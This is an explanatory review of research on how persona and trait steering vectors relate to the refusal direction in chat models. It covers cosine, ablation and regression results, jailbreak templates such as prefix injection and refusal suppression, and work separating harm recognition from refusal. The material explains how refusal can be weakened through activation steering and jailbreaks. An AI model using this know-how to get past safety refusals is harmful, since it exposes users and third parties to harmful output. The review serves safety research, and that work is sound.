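# How persona trait directions relate to the refusal direction in language models

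## Trait directions, the refusal direction and the tests that compare them

A chat model is a language model further trained to answer users as a helpful assistant. Part of that training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It may answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused if someone changes its personality by giving it an instruction, training it further or altering its internal activity while it runs. Researchers track this with the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. Most papers call it the attack success rate.

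Researchers can measure both refusal and personality as directions in a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Comparing the two directions may help to explain why a new personality weakens refusal. One possible explanation is direct overlap, in which the trait direction points partly against the refusal direction, so pushing the activations along the first also pushes them against the second. Another is that the personality lowers the model's internal estimate of how harmful the request is. It may also change the model's self-concept, which here means only its internal representation of which character it is playing and doesn't imply consciousness. Each of these explanations has to fit the evidence better than general disruption, the possibility that any strong interference with the activations breaks refusal, whatever the interference is about.

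### The residual stream and the difference of means

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, a paper on finding refusal directions automatically, write a layer as two additions:

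$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream at token $i$. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream as a vector, so a researcher who adds a vector from outside is performing the same kind of operation. Later layers receive the sum, with no marker to distinguish the researcher's vector from the rest.

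To find a vector that stands for some concept, researchers collect texts that show it ($P$) and texts that do not ($N$), record the stream $h_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ for each text $x$, and subtract one average from the other:

$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and keeps every systematic difference between them, including unintended ones. If the texts in $P$ are also longer, the direction will include length too. *Steering at the Source* (2026) raises a related worry about personality directions: the residual stream sums the output of all earlier layers, so it carries much that is unrelated to the personality.

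### How Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this subtraction to refusal. They gave chat models harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after each instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. They then took the difference between the averages for the harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions, which gave them a pool of candidate directions.

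They then picked one candidate by experiment. As Siu and colleagues describe the procedure, it scores each candidate on three things:

- whether adding it makes the model refuse harmless instructions,
- whether removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones, and
- whether removing it leaves the model's behaviour on harmless instructions about as it was. (The measure for this is the KL divergence, which says how far apart two probability distributions are, taken on the first token of the answer.)

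The winner is the candidate whose removal suppresses refusal most, among those that do acceptably on the other two counts.

This selection step justifies the name "refusal direction", because only the experiment shows that the chosen direction controls refusal. The candidates come from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so a candidate could track the harmfulness of the request and have little to do with refusing. Siu and colleagues point out a weakness in the scoring, which recognises a refusal by its typical opening tokens. An answer that starts "I can do that!" can count as a refusal because of its first word, and a refusal that starts "Here's why I cannot help" can be missed.

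Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the residual stream disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while removal gives evidence that it is necessary. They ran both tests on two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, counted an intervention as a success only if the answer stayed coherent, and found that one direction controlled refusal of harmful requests about as well as several did. Refusal has more structure in other settings, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

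### How researchers extract a trait direction

Several later papers borrow their method for finding personality trait directions from Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025). This method also takes a difference of means, computed from the model's own answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which builds persona vectors for a small Llama model, gives the steps in detail. The researchers had another language model write five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. The Llama model answered a fixed list of questions under every prompt, giving 400 answers in all. Each answer got a score for how strongly it showed the trait. The researchers kept answers scoring above 50 from the prompts that called for the trait, and answers scoring below 50 from the others. They averaged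 the stream over all tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each group, and took the difference between the two group averages. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adopts Chen and colleagues' extraction and also averages over response tokens.

The filter also keeps refusals out of the "nasty" average, because a model told to act nasty sometimes refuses. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for hundreds of characters and traits with methods similar to Chen and colleagues'. They had an automated judge label such refusals and left them out.

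Other papers read the stream in other places:

- Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, take the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
- Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use multiple-choice questions. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the answer letter, and they read the stream at that letter.
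- *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five traits of personality psychology, matched for length, topic and grammar. It takes the stream at the last token, scales the result to length 1 and flips its sign to get the low end of the trait.

The "openness direction" in one paper may differ from that in another, so cosines from different papers are not strictly comparable. The choice of trait also affects the comparison. Zhong and Li's safety experiments use a trait they call "compliant", which in plain English is already close to the opposite of refusing. Li and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours with no explicit tie to refusal, so that any overlap they found would not simply result from that choice.

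### Steering, projection, ablation and cosine similarity

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one layer and one token, $v$ a trait direction, and $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Steering means adding the trait direction with some strength $\alpha$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes towards the opposite of the trait. The projection $h \cdot \hat{r}$ is a single number that measures how far the stream extends along the refusal direction. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree, whatever their lengths:

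$$\cos(v, \hat{r}) = \frac{v \cdot \hat{r}}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert \hat{r} \rVert}$$

It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Ablation removes the component along one direction, and researchers do it to two different objects, the activations and the steering vector:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v' = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

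The two formulas look similar but describe different experiments. The left one removes the refusal signal from the model's activations, and the model stops refusing. The right one removes the component along $\hat{r}$ from the steering vector, so that adding $v'$ no longer moves the residual stream along the refusal direction at that layer. Any refusal signal the request produced remains in the activations. If steering with $v$ weakens refusal and steering with $v'$ does not, the component along $\hat{r}$ caused the weakening. Zhong and Li also ablate the trait direction from the activations of a model they have already steered, to see whether refusal returns.

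The cosine between two random directions gives a baseline for judging whether a measured cosine is large. If we rotate a 4,096-dimensional space so that one random direction lies along the first axis, and scale the other to length 1, the cosine is the first entry of the other. The squares of its 4,096 entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/4,096 on average, and a typical entry has size $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. This follows from geometry alone, but Zhong and Li also checked it in practice, and every cosine they computed with a random direction was below 0.045 in size.

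The reported cosine between the compliant direction and the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is −0.18. Its magnitude is more than eleven times the typical chance value, so the two directions are related, but they are also nearly perpendicular, at an angle of about 100 degrees. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other direction. Here $0.18^2$ is about 0.03, so about 3% of the compliant direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction.

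It would be easy to conclude that overlap is too small to matter, and Zhong and Li do conclude that direct cancellation cannot explain the loss of refusal. The arithmetic does not quite license this. Steering changes the projection on the refusal direction by

$$h' \cdot \hat{r} - h \cdot \hat{r} = \alpha \lVert v \rVert \cos(v, \hat{r})$$

which depends on the cosine itself and not on its square, and also on the length of the push. Suppose that the added vector has length 10. At a cosine of −0.18 it lowers the projection by 1.8. If harmful and harmless requests in that model lie 2 units apart along the refusal direction, this nearly closes the gap; if they lie 20 apart, it hardly matters. (These lengths are invented for illustration.) A small cosine with a strong push can still do damage.

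Random directions are also a weak baseline, because two directions extracted from the same model by the same kind of subtraction may well have a slightly positive or negative cosine similarity for uninteresting reasons. Zhong and Li measured −0.12 in the same Llama model between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant character from other characters. The −0.18 is less striking compared with that value than with the 0.016 for random directions.

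### From request to refusal in three stages

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, sketch how a harmful request leads to a refusal:

1. Recognising harm. In the early to middle layers, the model computes from the request whether it is one to refuse.
2. Forming the refusal signal. In the middle layers, the result goes into the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across tokens.
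3. Expressing it. Later layers read the signal, and if it is strong enough the model writes a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues' experiments mainly concern the second stage. Lee, Breck and Arditi described the first and third as poorly understood, and studied the first in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. They calculated which small changes to the stream at an early layer would most increase its projection on the refusal direction at a later layer. To interpret those changes, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, most of which a person can label. They tested harmless requests that the model normally answers. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, one feature that stood out was "infectious disease". When they added it to the stream, the model refused, and the refusal mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen.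 This is decent evidence that the refusal signal has causes in earlier layers and that some of them concern the content of the request. The evidence comes from three hand-written prompts and one early layer, which they say they chose arbitrarily.

Separate evidence suggests that a model can recognise harm without forming the refusal signal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Under some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal), the refusal disappeared but the model still represented the request as harmful. Researchers therefore cannot assume from a failure to refuse that the model failed to recognise harm.

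Most of the explanations from the opening can be matched to a stage on this path. A changed reading of harm acts at the first stage, and the refusal signal is weak because less went into it. Direct overlap acts at the second, where the trait direction subtracts from the same running total that contains the refusal signal. A changed self-concept fits most naturally at the third, where Zhong and Li put it. The signal is then intact but no longer leads to a refusal. This explanation is the hardest to pin down, because a model playing another character might represent the request differently from the start. General disruption could act at any stage.

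### What each explanation predicts

The cosine between a trait direction and the refusal direction measures how closely the two align. Li and colleagues check whether traits with more negative cosines also raise harmful compliance more, but this is a correlation, and some other property of the traits could produce both. They therefore follow it with an ablation, removing the refusal component from each steering vector. Ablation is a causal test because the experimenter changes one component and observes what happens to refusal. Activation patching is also a causal test. The experimenter runs the model once as normal and once with the new personality, then copies activations from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and token. If refusal returns, the copied activations carried the difference responsible for its loss.

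The table gives the predictions of each explanation in its pure form.

| Explanation | Cosine between trait and refusal directions | Removing the refusal component from the steering vector | Intervening at different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct overlap | Negative for traits that weaken refusal; the more negative, the larger the effect | Refusal largely returns | The refusal signal drops at the layer where steering acts; adding it back there or soon after restores refusal |
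| Changed reading of harm | Can be near zero | Refusal stays weak | The harmfulness signal drops first; restoring it, or adding the refusal direction in the middle layers, brings refusal back |
| Changed self-concept | Can be near zero; the trait should instead move the model away from its assistant character | Refusal stays weak | Harmfulness and refusal signals form as usual; only late interventions, or removing the trait direction late, bring refusal back |
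| General disruption | No relation to the effect | No more help than removing a random component of the same size | Strength matters more than direction; random vectors of equal length do as much harm |

Real results will be less tidy, mainly because each layer computes from what earlier layers left in the residual stream. A steering vector with its refusal component removed does not change the activation along the refusal direction at the layer where it is added, but it does change the input to the following layers, so the refusal signal may still fall a few layers later. If refusal stays weak after the ablation, direct overlap becomes a less likely explanation, but tests at different layers are still needed to tell whether steering changed the model's reading of harm or its self-concept.

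A return of refusal is easier to interpret. The ablation also shortens the steering vector, and weaker steering would do less harm anyway, but this can explain very little of the return because the vector keeps more than 98% of its length at a cosine of −0.18.

Experiments also need controls for general disruption to the model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of refusals on politically sensitive topics, ablates directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction on five models, to test whether refusal falls whichever direction is removed. Scoring needs a separate category for unintelligible answers, because otherwise a drop in the refusal rate may mean only that the model has stopped producing sensible text. Zhong and Li sort answers into refusals, answers that get past refusal, and degenerate text, and Li and colleagues' automated judge has a similar category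 for incomprehensible answers.

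## The view that trait directions push directly against refusal

The simplest explanation for why a personality weakens refusal is that its trait direction points against the refusal direction. Li and colleagues defend this view, claiming that the impact of steering on safety is "not semantic but geometric", meaning that it depends on how far the two directions oppose each other, whatever the trait means.

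The steering vector splits into a part along the refusal direction and the part $v'$ that remains after ablation:

$$\alpha v = \alpha \lVert v \rVert \cos(v, \hat{r})\,\hat{r} + \alpha v'$$

If the first term is what weakens refusal, subtracting a vector should have the opposite effect to adding it. Adding it should also make the model mistakenly refuse fewer harmless requests. Li and colleagues' experiments bear on these predictions and on those about cosine similarity and ablation.

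### Nine trait vectors in six models

Li and colleagues built vectors for nine behaviours: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness, self-awareness as a text model, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), survival instinct, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They added these vectors to Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

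The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers areas such as harassment, disinformation and privacy violations. The researchers presented each request once as written and once inside each of two simple jailbreak templates. Prefix injection is meant to fix how the answer opens, and refusal suppression is meant to rule out the wording of a refusal.

On plain requests, steering changed the harmful-compliance rate by an average of only 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points across all vectors and strengths, depending on the model. The shifts were much larger with the jailbreak templates, averaging up to about 21 points in Qwen 14B under prefix injection. The largest single increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. Under the overlap account, this may be because a jailbreak has already brought the refusal signal close to the level at which the model stops refusing,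 so a small further push decides the outcome. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Subtracting a vector roughly reversed the effect of adding it. This is good evidence against general disruption, which should weaken refusal in both cases. Very few answers were unintelligible, and Li and colleagues excluded those when they computed the rate. They also checked three of the vectors on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Scores changed by less than 4 points in four of the models, but Llama 2 lost up to 8.5 points and one vector raised Qwen 7B's score by 12.3. Gemma's score stayed at 22%, but this is weaker evidence that the vectors left its abilities intact, because guessing gives 25%.

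Results on harmless requests also match the account's predictions. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points against the refusal direction, reduced mistaken refusals. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights points along the refusal direction and increased them sharply.

### The regression on cosine similarity

To test whether the cosine predicts the safety effect, Li and colleagues first reduced each vector's effect to one number. They took the harmful-compliance rate $C$ at the strongest positive and strongest negative steering and divided the difference by the distance between the two strengths:

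$$s(v) = \frac{C(1.5) - C(-1.5)}{3}$$

A positive $s$ means that steering towards the trait makes the model comply with more harmful requests. For each model they then fitted a straight line through the nine vectors:

$$s(v) = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat{r}) + \varepsilon$$

The overlap account predicts a negative $\gamma_1$. In Qwen 7B under prefix injection, $\gamma_1$ was −125, so for a vector with a cosine 0.1 lower than another's, the line predicts 12.5 more points of harmful compliance per unit of steering strength. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation between vectors that the line explains.

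| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

In 17 of the 18 cases, the line slopes downwards and the relationship is statistically significant. The exception is Qwen 3B under prefix injection, where steering changed harmful compliance by only 1.4 points on average. That left little for the cosine to predict, but this can be only part of the reason, because the effects in Llama 2 on plain requests were almost as small and the line fitted well. The same Qwen 3B vectors follow the pattern in the other two settings, so the exception only slightly weakens the account.

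The coefficients also show that small cosines went with large effects. Compliance rates lie between 0 and 100%, so $s$ can't go beyond about ±33. In Qwen 32B under prefix injection, $\gamma_1$ was −193, and a line that steep covers the whole possible range of $s$ when the cosine changes by about 0.35. The nine cosines in that model must therefore lie fairly close together, perhaps between −0.2 and 0.2 if they centre on zero.

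Li and colleagues interpret the steeper lines of the larger models as greater sensitivity to overlap with refusal. The coefficient does grow with size across the Qwen models under both templates, but on plain requests it stays between −20 and −29 with no clear trend. Longer steering vectors could also explain the steeper lines, because they push harder at the same cosine even if the model is no more sensitive. In a later paper, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, two of the same researchers (Li and Kasneci, 2026) trained their method with weaker steering in Qwen 14B than in two smaller models because its activations are larger at the layer they steered.

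A weakness of $s$ is that it uses only the two ends of the range, so if adding and subtracting a vector both raised harmful compliance by 20 points, $s$ would be zero and the regression would show no effect. Li and Kasneci found something like this in Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model than the Llama in the first study. Averaged over three behaviours, the strongest steering in either direction raised harmful compliance in five of seven test conditions. In the two Qwen models they tested, the increase came almost entirely from positive steering. Direct overlap alone can't explain the Llama result, because the first term changes sign with $\alpha$, so one of the two directions should have strengthened refusal.

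### Traits whose meaning and safety effect disagree

The overlap account is most useful where a trait's name gives the wrong prediction. Some results match intuition, such as sycophantic models being more willing to go along with requests, including harmful ones. But Li and colleagues found that steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, a hostile attitude, generally made models refuse more, as did steering towards coordination with other AIs, a behaviour that worries safety researchers. Self-awareness, which sounds harmless, was among the traits that weakened refusal most.

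Corrigibility is a more surprising case because safety researchers generally want models to have it. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing steering vectors, found that a corrigibility vector raised harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B from 28.7% to 45.0%. *Persona Non Grata* applies the overlap account to the Big Five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, where conscientiousness is the trait most opposed to refusal.

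If only the component along the refusal direction matters, none of this is paradoxical, because a vector for an admirable trait can point against refusal and a vector for an ugly one can point along it. The cosines in Li and colleagues' study have the signs this view predicts. They are negative for sycophancy and self-awareness, and positive for opposition to LGBTQ rights and coordination with other AIs.

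This explains the safety effect of each vector but not why the vector points where it does. "Geometric" and "semantic" are also less opposed than the slogan suggests, because the direction is determined by what the contrasting texts used to build it have in common. A vector built from expressions of opposition might share something with refusal because both involve objecting, and corrigibility might share something with compliance because both involve agreeing to what a person asks. In that case, the direction would still depend on meaning, but on a part of the meaning that the label doesn't name.

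### What happened when the researchers removed the refusal component

For their causal test, Li and colleagues ablated the refusal component from every steering vector, but not from the model's own activations, and steered again with the ablated vectors. They then compared the average absolute change in the harmful-compliance rate that the original and ablated vectors produced across all behaviours and steering strengths.

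The shifts shrank in all 18 combinations of model and setting. Averaged over the three settings, the reduction was 25% in Llama 2, 15% in Gemma, 19% to 20% in the three larger Qwen models, and 11% in Qwen 3B. In Qwen 14B under prefix injection, where steering had the largest average effect, the mean shift fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

Removing the refusal component consistently reduced the shift, which supports a causal role for that component. But about four fifths of the shift remained, and nearly all of it should have disappeared if direct overlap were the complete explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation doesn't fully restore baseline safety and claim only that the component accounts for part of the effect.

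Aravindan and colleagues ran a similar test on corrigibility and survival-instinct vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed their refusal vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers to harmful prompts, which keeps the harmfulness of the request constant. They also rescaled each ablated vector to its original length, so weaker steering could not account for any recovery. In Qwen, removing the refusal component again failed to restore safety fully. In Llama, it also weakened the behaviour the vector was meant to produce.

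Li and colleagues offer two reasons for the shortfall. First, refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025, so a vector perpendicular to one of them may still push against the others. The overlap account would then apply to a refusal subspace instead of a single direction. Li and Kasneci followed this idea when they later trained a separate direction to remove from each vector, which restored safety far better. Second, later layers may turn the remaining part of the vector into a push against refusal. This explanation departs further from the overlap account, since the damage then depends on how the rest of the vector affects the model.

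In most of the regressions, the cosine accounts for 85% or more of the variation between vectors, but removing the component it measures takes away only about a fifth of the effect. This may be because the cosine is correlated with something else that does most of the damage. Suppose the nine vectors differ mainly in how much they contain of one shared direction $c$, which roughly represents going along with the user, and suppose $c$ has a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction (a figure invented for illustration). Vectors with more of $c$ would have more negative cosines and also do more damage, so the regression would fit very well. But only 9% of the squared length of $c$ lies along the refusal direction, and the ablation would leave the rest in place. The ablation result should carry more weight because the regression would look much the same whether the refusal component did most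 of the damage or little of it.

### How much can nine vectors show?

Each regression line is fitted to nine points. The correlation in Qwen 7B under prefix injection is −0.92, and the standard 95% confidence interval for nine points is about −0.98 to −0.66. In Qwen 14B on plain requests, the correlation is −0.78 and the interval is about −0.95 to −0.24. The sign of the relationship is therefore fairly secure within a model, but the high $R^2$ values are not precise.

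The cosines are also bimodal, according to Li and colleagues, with one group of vectors opposed to refusal and another aligned with it. A straight line through two separate clusters fits well almost regardless of the pattern within each cluster, so the regressions may show mainly that the two groups differ. They are weaker evidence that a slightly more negative cosine does slightly more damage.

The pattern recurs across three model families and three settings, which is evidence that it isn't just noise, but the 18 regressions are far from 18 independent tests. They all use the same nine behaviours, and four of the six models are Qwens. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, compared 40 sets of questions in two models from different families and found that how well a vector steers depends mostly on the questions, with a rank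 correlation of 0.77 between the models. If safety effects carry over between models in the same way, adding more models does little to make up for having few traits. More traits would be easy to find, because the question collection that Tan and colleagues used has over 100 categories.

This objection applies less to the ablation result, which comes from comparing each vector with an altered copy of itself. The small sample still limits how far the result can be generalised to other traits.

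### Whether multiple-choice vectors are personas

All nine vectors come from a multiple-choice method that *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced, which compares activations at the letters of two opposite answers. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak less formally and use more slang, and the two answers are to accept the change or decline it. "Corrigible" here means choosing answers that accept the change, which is much narrower than having a corrigible character.

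The vectors may not capture even that much. Tan and colleagues found that for several sets of questions, steering pushed almost half of the inputs away from the intended answer. The effect also depended on whether the intended answer was A or B, or Yes or No, even though they had balanced these when building the vectors. Results varied among the behaviours that Li and colleagues later used. Steering had a fairly consistent effect on corrigibility, but the questions about immediate reward split into two clusters that responded differently.

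This objection weakens the argument from odd cases more than the regression, because the equation at the start of this section holds for any vector, whatever its label. If the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights doesn't mainly represent that attitude, and partly separates "no" from "yes", for instance, then its tendency to strengthen refusal doesn't conflict with its meaning and may only show that the label is wrong.

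There is some evidence that the vectors encode more than answer letters. Panickssery and colleagues tested them on open-ended questions in Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The average corrigibility score rose from 2.8 to 4.7 when they added the vector and fell to 2.3 when they subtracted it. So the vector changes free text in the intended direction, at least for this behaviour. But changing one behaviour is much less than producing a persona with several traits and a consistent manner of speaking.

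Vectors extracted from open-ended answers provide a better test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used Chen and colleagues' method to extract such vectors for sycophancy and hallucination in three models. They added each vector while fine-tuning a model on data that showed the trait, then removed it for testing. The added vector is meant to supply the trait during training, so that training builds less of it into the model's weights.

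With the hallucination vector, the harmful-compliance rate on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. The models' tendency to hallucinate fell much less and stayed at 70% or above. With the sycophancy vector, the changes in safety were small, and their direction varied by benchmark. So for open-ended persona vectors too, the effect on safety can differ from the effect on the trait, which is consistent with the overlap account. But Tang and colleagues did not measure cosines with the refusal direction, and the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal before any steering. Much of the improvement may come from preventing that damage.

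## The view that personas change how harmful a request looks

Li and colleagues' steering vectors kept about four fifths of their effect on harmful compliance after the refusal component was removed, so personas probably also weaken refusal in some other way. The recognition view is that the persona makes the model represent the request as less harmful, so little refusal signal forms even though the refusal mechanism still works.

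This view is right only if models have a representation of harm that is separate from refusal and helps cause it, and personas reduce that representation's activation. There is good evidence that such a representation exists, but much less that a model's own persona reduces its activation.

### Where models represent harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied two Llama models and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts between the instruction and the answer. Attention gives both positions access to the whole instruction, so any difference between them can't be due to one position missing part of the request.

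Ordinary requests don't reveal what each position represents, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The researchers therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They first averaged the activations of the normal cases to get two cluster centres, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests. They then compared the activation $h$ of each exception with both centres:

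$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

A request is grouped with the harmful cluster if $s$ is positive and with the harmless cluster if $s$ is negative. In all three models, at the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered mostly fell in the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused mostly fell in the harmless cluster. At the later token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

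The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two cluster centres at the instruction token. Its average cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. A stronger harm signal can cause refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction, but it worked much less well in the other two models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports a weak cosine between harmfulness and refusal directions in multi-turn attacks.

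However, the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In *HARC*, a paper on training models to refuse whenever they recognise harm, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the two at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged only in the late layers. This makes the overlap account harder to distinguish from the recognition view. A trait direction that points against refusal in a middle layer of this model probably points against harmfulness there too, so a negative cosine with refusal can't show which of the two matters.

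### The reply-inversion task

Steering a model towards harmfulness and steering it towards refusal can both make it refuse an ordinary request. Zhao and colleagues designed a task to separate the two effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Steering towards harmfulness should then make the model recognise harm and reply "Certainly", while steering towards refusal should make it reply "No", which resembles a refusal.

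Qwen2 was asked whether requests were harmful. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Qwen2 begin to reply "Certainly", as if they were dangerous, but adding the refusal direction generally did not change its reply. On harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", and steering against the refusal direction did not. Results were similar in the other models and with other wordings of the question.

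The evidence is strongest for the harmfulness direction, because it moved the model towards "Certainly", a word that a general push to refuse would make less likely. The result for the refusal direction is more ambiguous. If this direction simply makes "No" more likely, the model will reply "No" however harmful it judges the request to be. Steering harmless requests against the refusal direction also tended to produce "Certainly". A weaker refusal signal is unlikely to make harmless requests look dangerous, so this direction probably acts largely on the wording of the reply. The task therefore shows that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm, but doesn't rule out that the refusal direction does too.

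Zhao and colleagues also used the cluster scores to examine jailbreaks, averaging $s$ over layers at each of the two tokens. Some jailbreaks left recognition of harm intact, but persuasion jailbreaks, which rephrase a request to argue for an answer, sometimes pushed the harm score below zero. Refusal can therefore fail because the model doesn't recognize a request as harmful, and the recognition view is correct only if personas also weaken that recognition.

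### How the reading of a request affects refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi, in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, approached the link between harm and refusal from the other end, by searching an early layer for features that strengthen the refusal signal. With $R$ for the projection on the refusal direction, $x$ for the early activations and $d_i$ for a feature's direction, they scored each feature by

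$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

Strengthening a feature with a large positive value should strengthen refusal, and strengthening one with a negative value should weaken it. One request, which the model normally answers, asked for a strategy for hugging a person. For this request, features for sexual content and domination had high values, and features for greetings and farewells had the most negative values. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, the features with high values concerned scams and fakery.

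The same words can therefore support both a dangerous and an innocent reading, and the balance between them affects the refusal signal. Adding the top features for the hugging request raised $R$ much more than adding random features did. The researchers steered only the prompt tokens, so they changed how the model processed the request without directly steering the answer. A persona that strengthened the innocent readings would weaken refusal as the recognition view describes.

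Their steering tests started from requests the model already answered, though, so they show that a more alarming reading can cause refusal but not that a more innocent one can remove it. In a discussion below the post, the researchers called their three prompts "very cherry-picked" and said the method works for requests near the border between refusal and compliance.

The result can give only limited support to the view that personas change how harmful a request looks, because openly harmful requests leave less room for an innocent reading. According to Zhao and colleagues, the harmfulness features in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) often correspond to dangerous words in the prompt. Adding a persona leaves those words in place, so it should not easily change recognition that depends on them.

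### Personas of the user and charitable readings

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that a persona can change how a model interprets a request. The personas in this study describe the user rather than the model. The researchers built steering vectors to change how Llama 2 13B represents the user, for example as selfish, altruistic or law-abiding.

The model refused every request in a standard harmful set, so the researchers used a version with less obvious wording, and the model answered 39% of those requests. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised this to 52%, a larger increase than steering against refusal itself produced. The steering had much less effect on requests that the rewording had made harmless, which is some evidence that it wasn't just disrupting the model generally.

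To find out why, they used Patchscopes, a method for describing a model's activations in words. It copies an activation from the model's processing of one text into a placeholder in a second text, which the model then continues. If the second text is a request to describe what the placeholder stands for, the continuation gives a rough description of what the activation represents.

They first applied this to the neutral phrase "They are likely to". Subtracting the selfish vector produced continuations that mentioned asking for consent and keeping information confidential. Adding it often produced continuations that suggested bad intentions, such as trying to obtain personal information. They then used harmful requests as the first text and asked about the motive. With the selfish vector subtracted, the model attributed a request for misinformation to someone who wanted a fictional study for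 a thought experiment, and it described a request about selling products similar to popular brands as an attempt to avoid plagiarism.

For a numerical test, they had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word:

$$M = \frac{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{bad}}}$$

This value runs from −1 to 1. The steered model's value minus the unsteered model's value was higher when the selfish vector was subtracted than when it was added.

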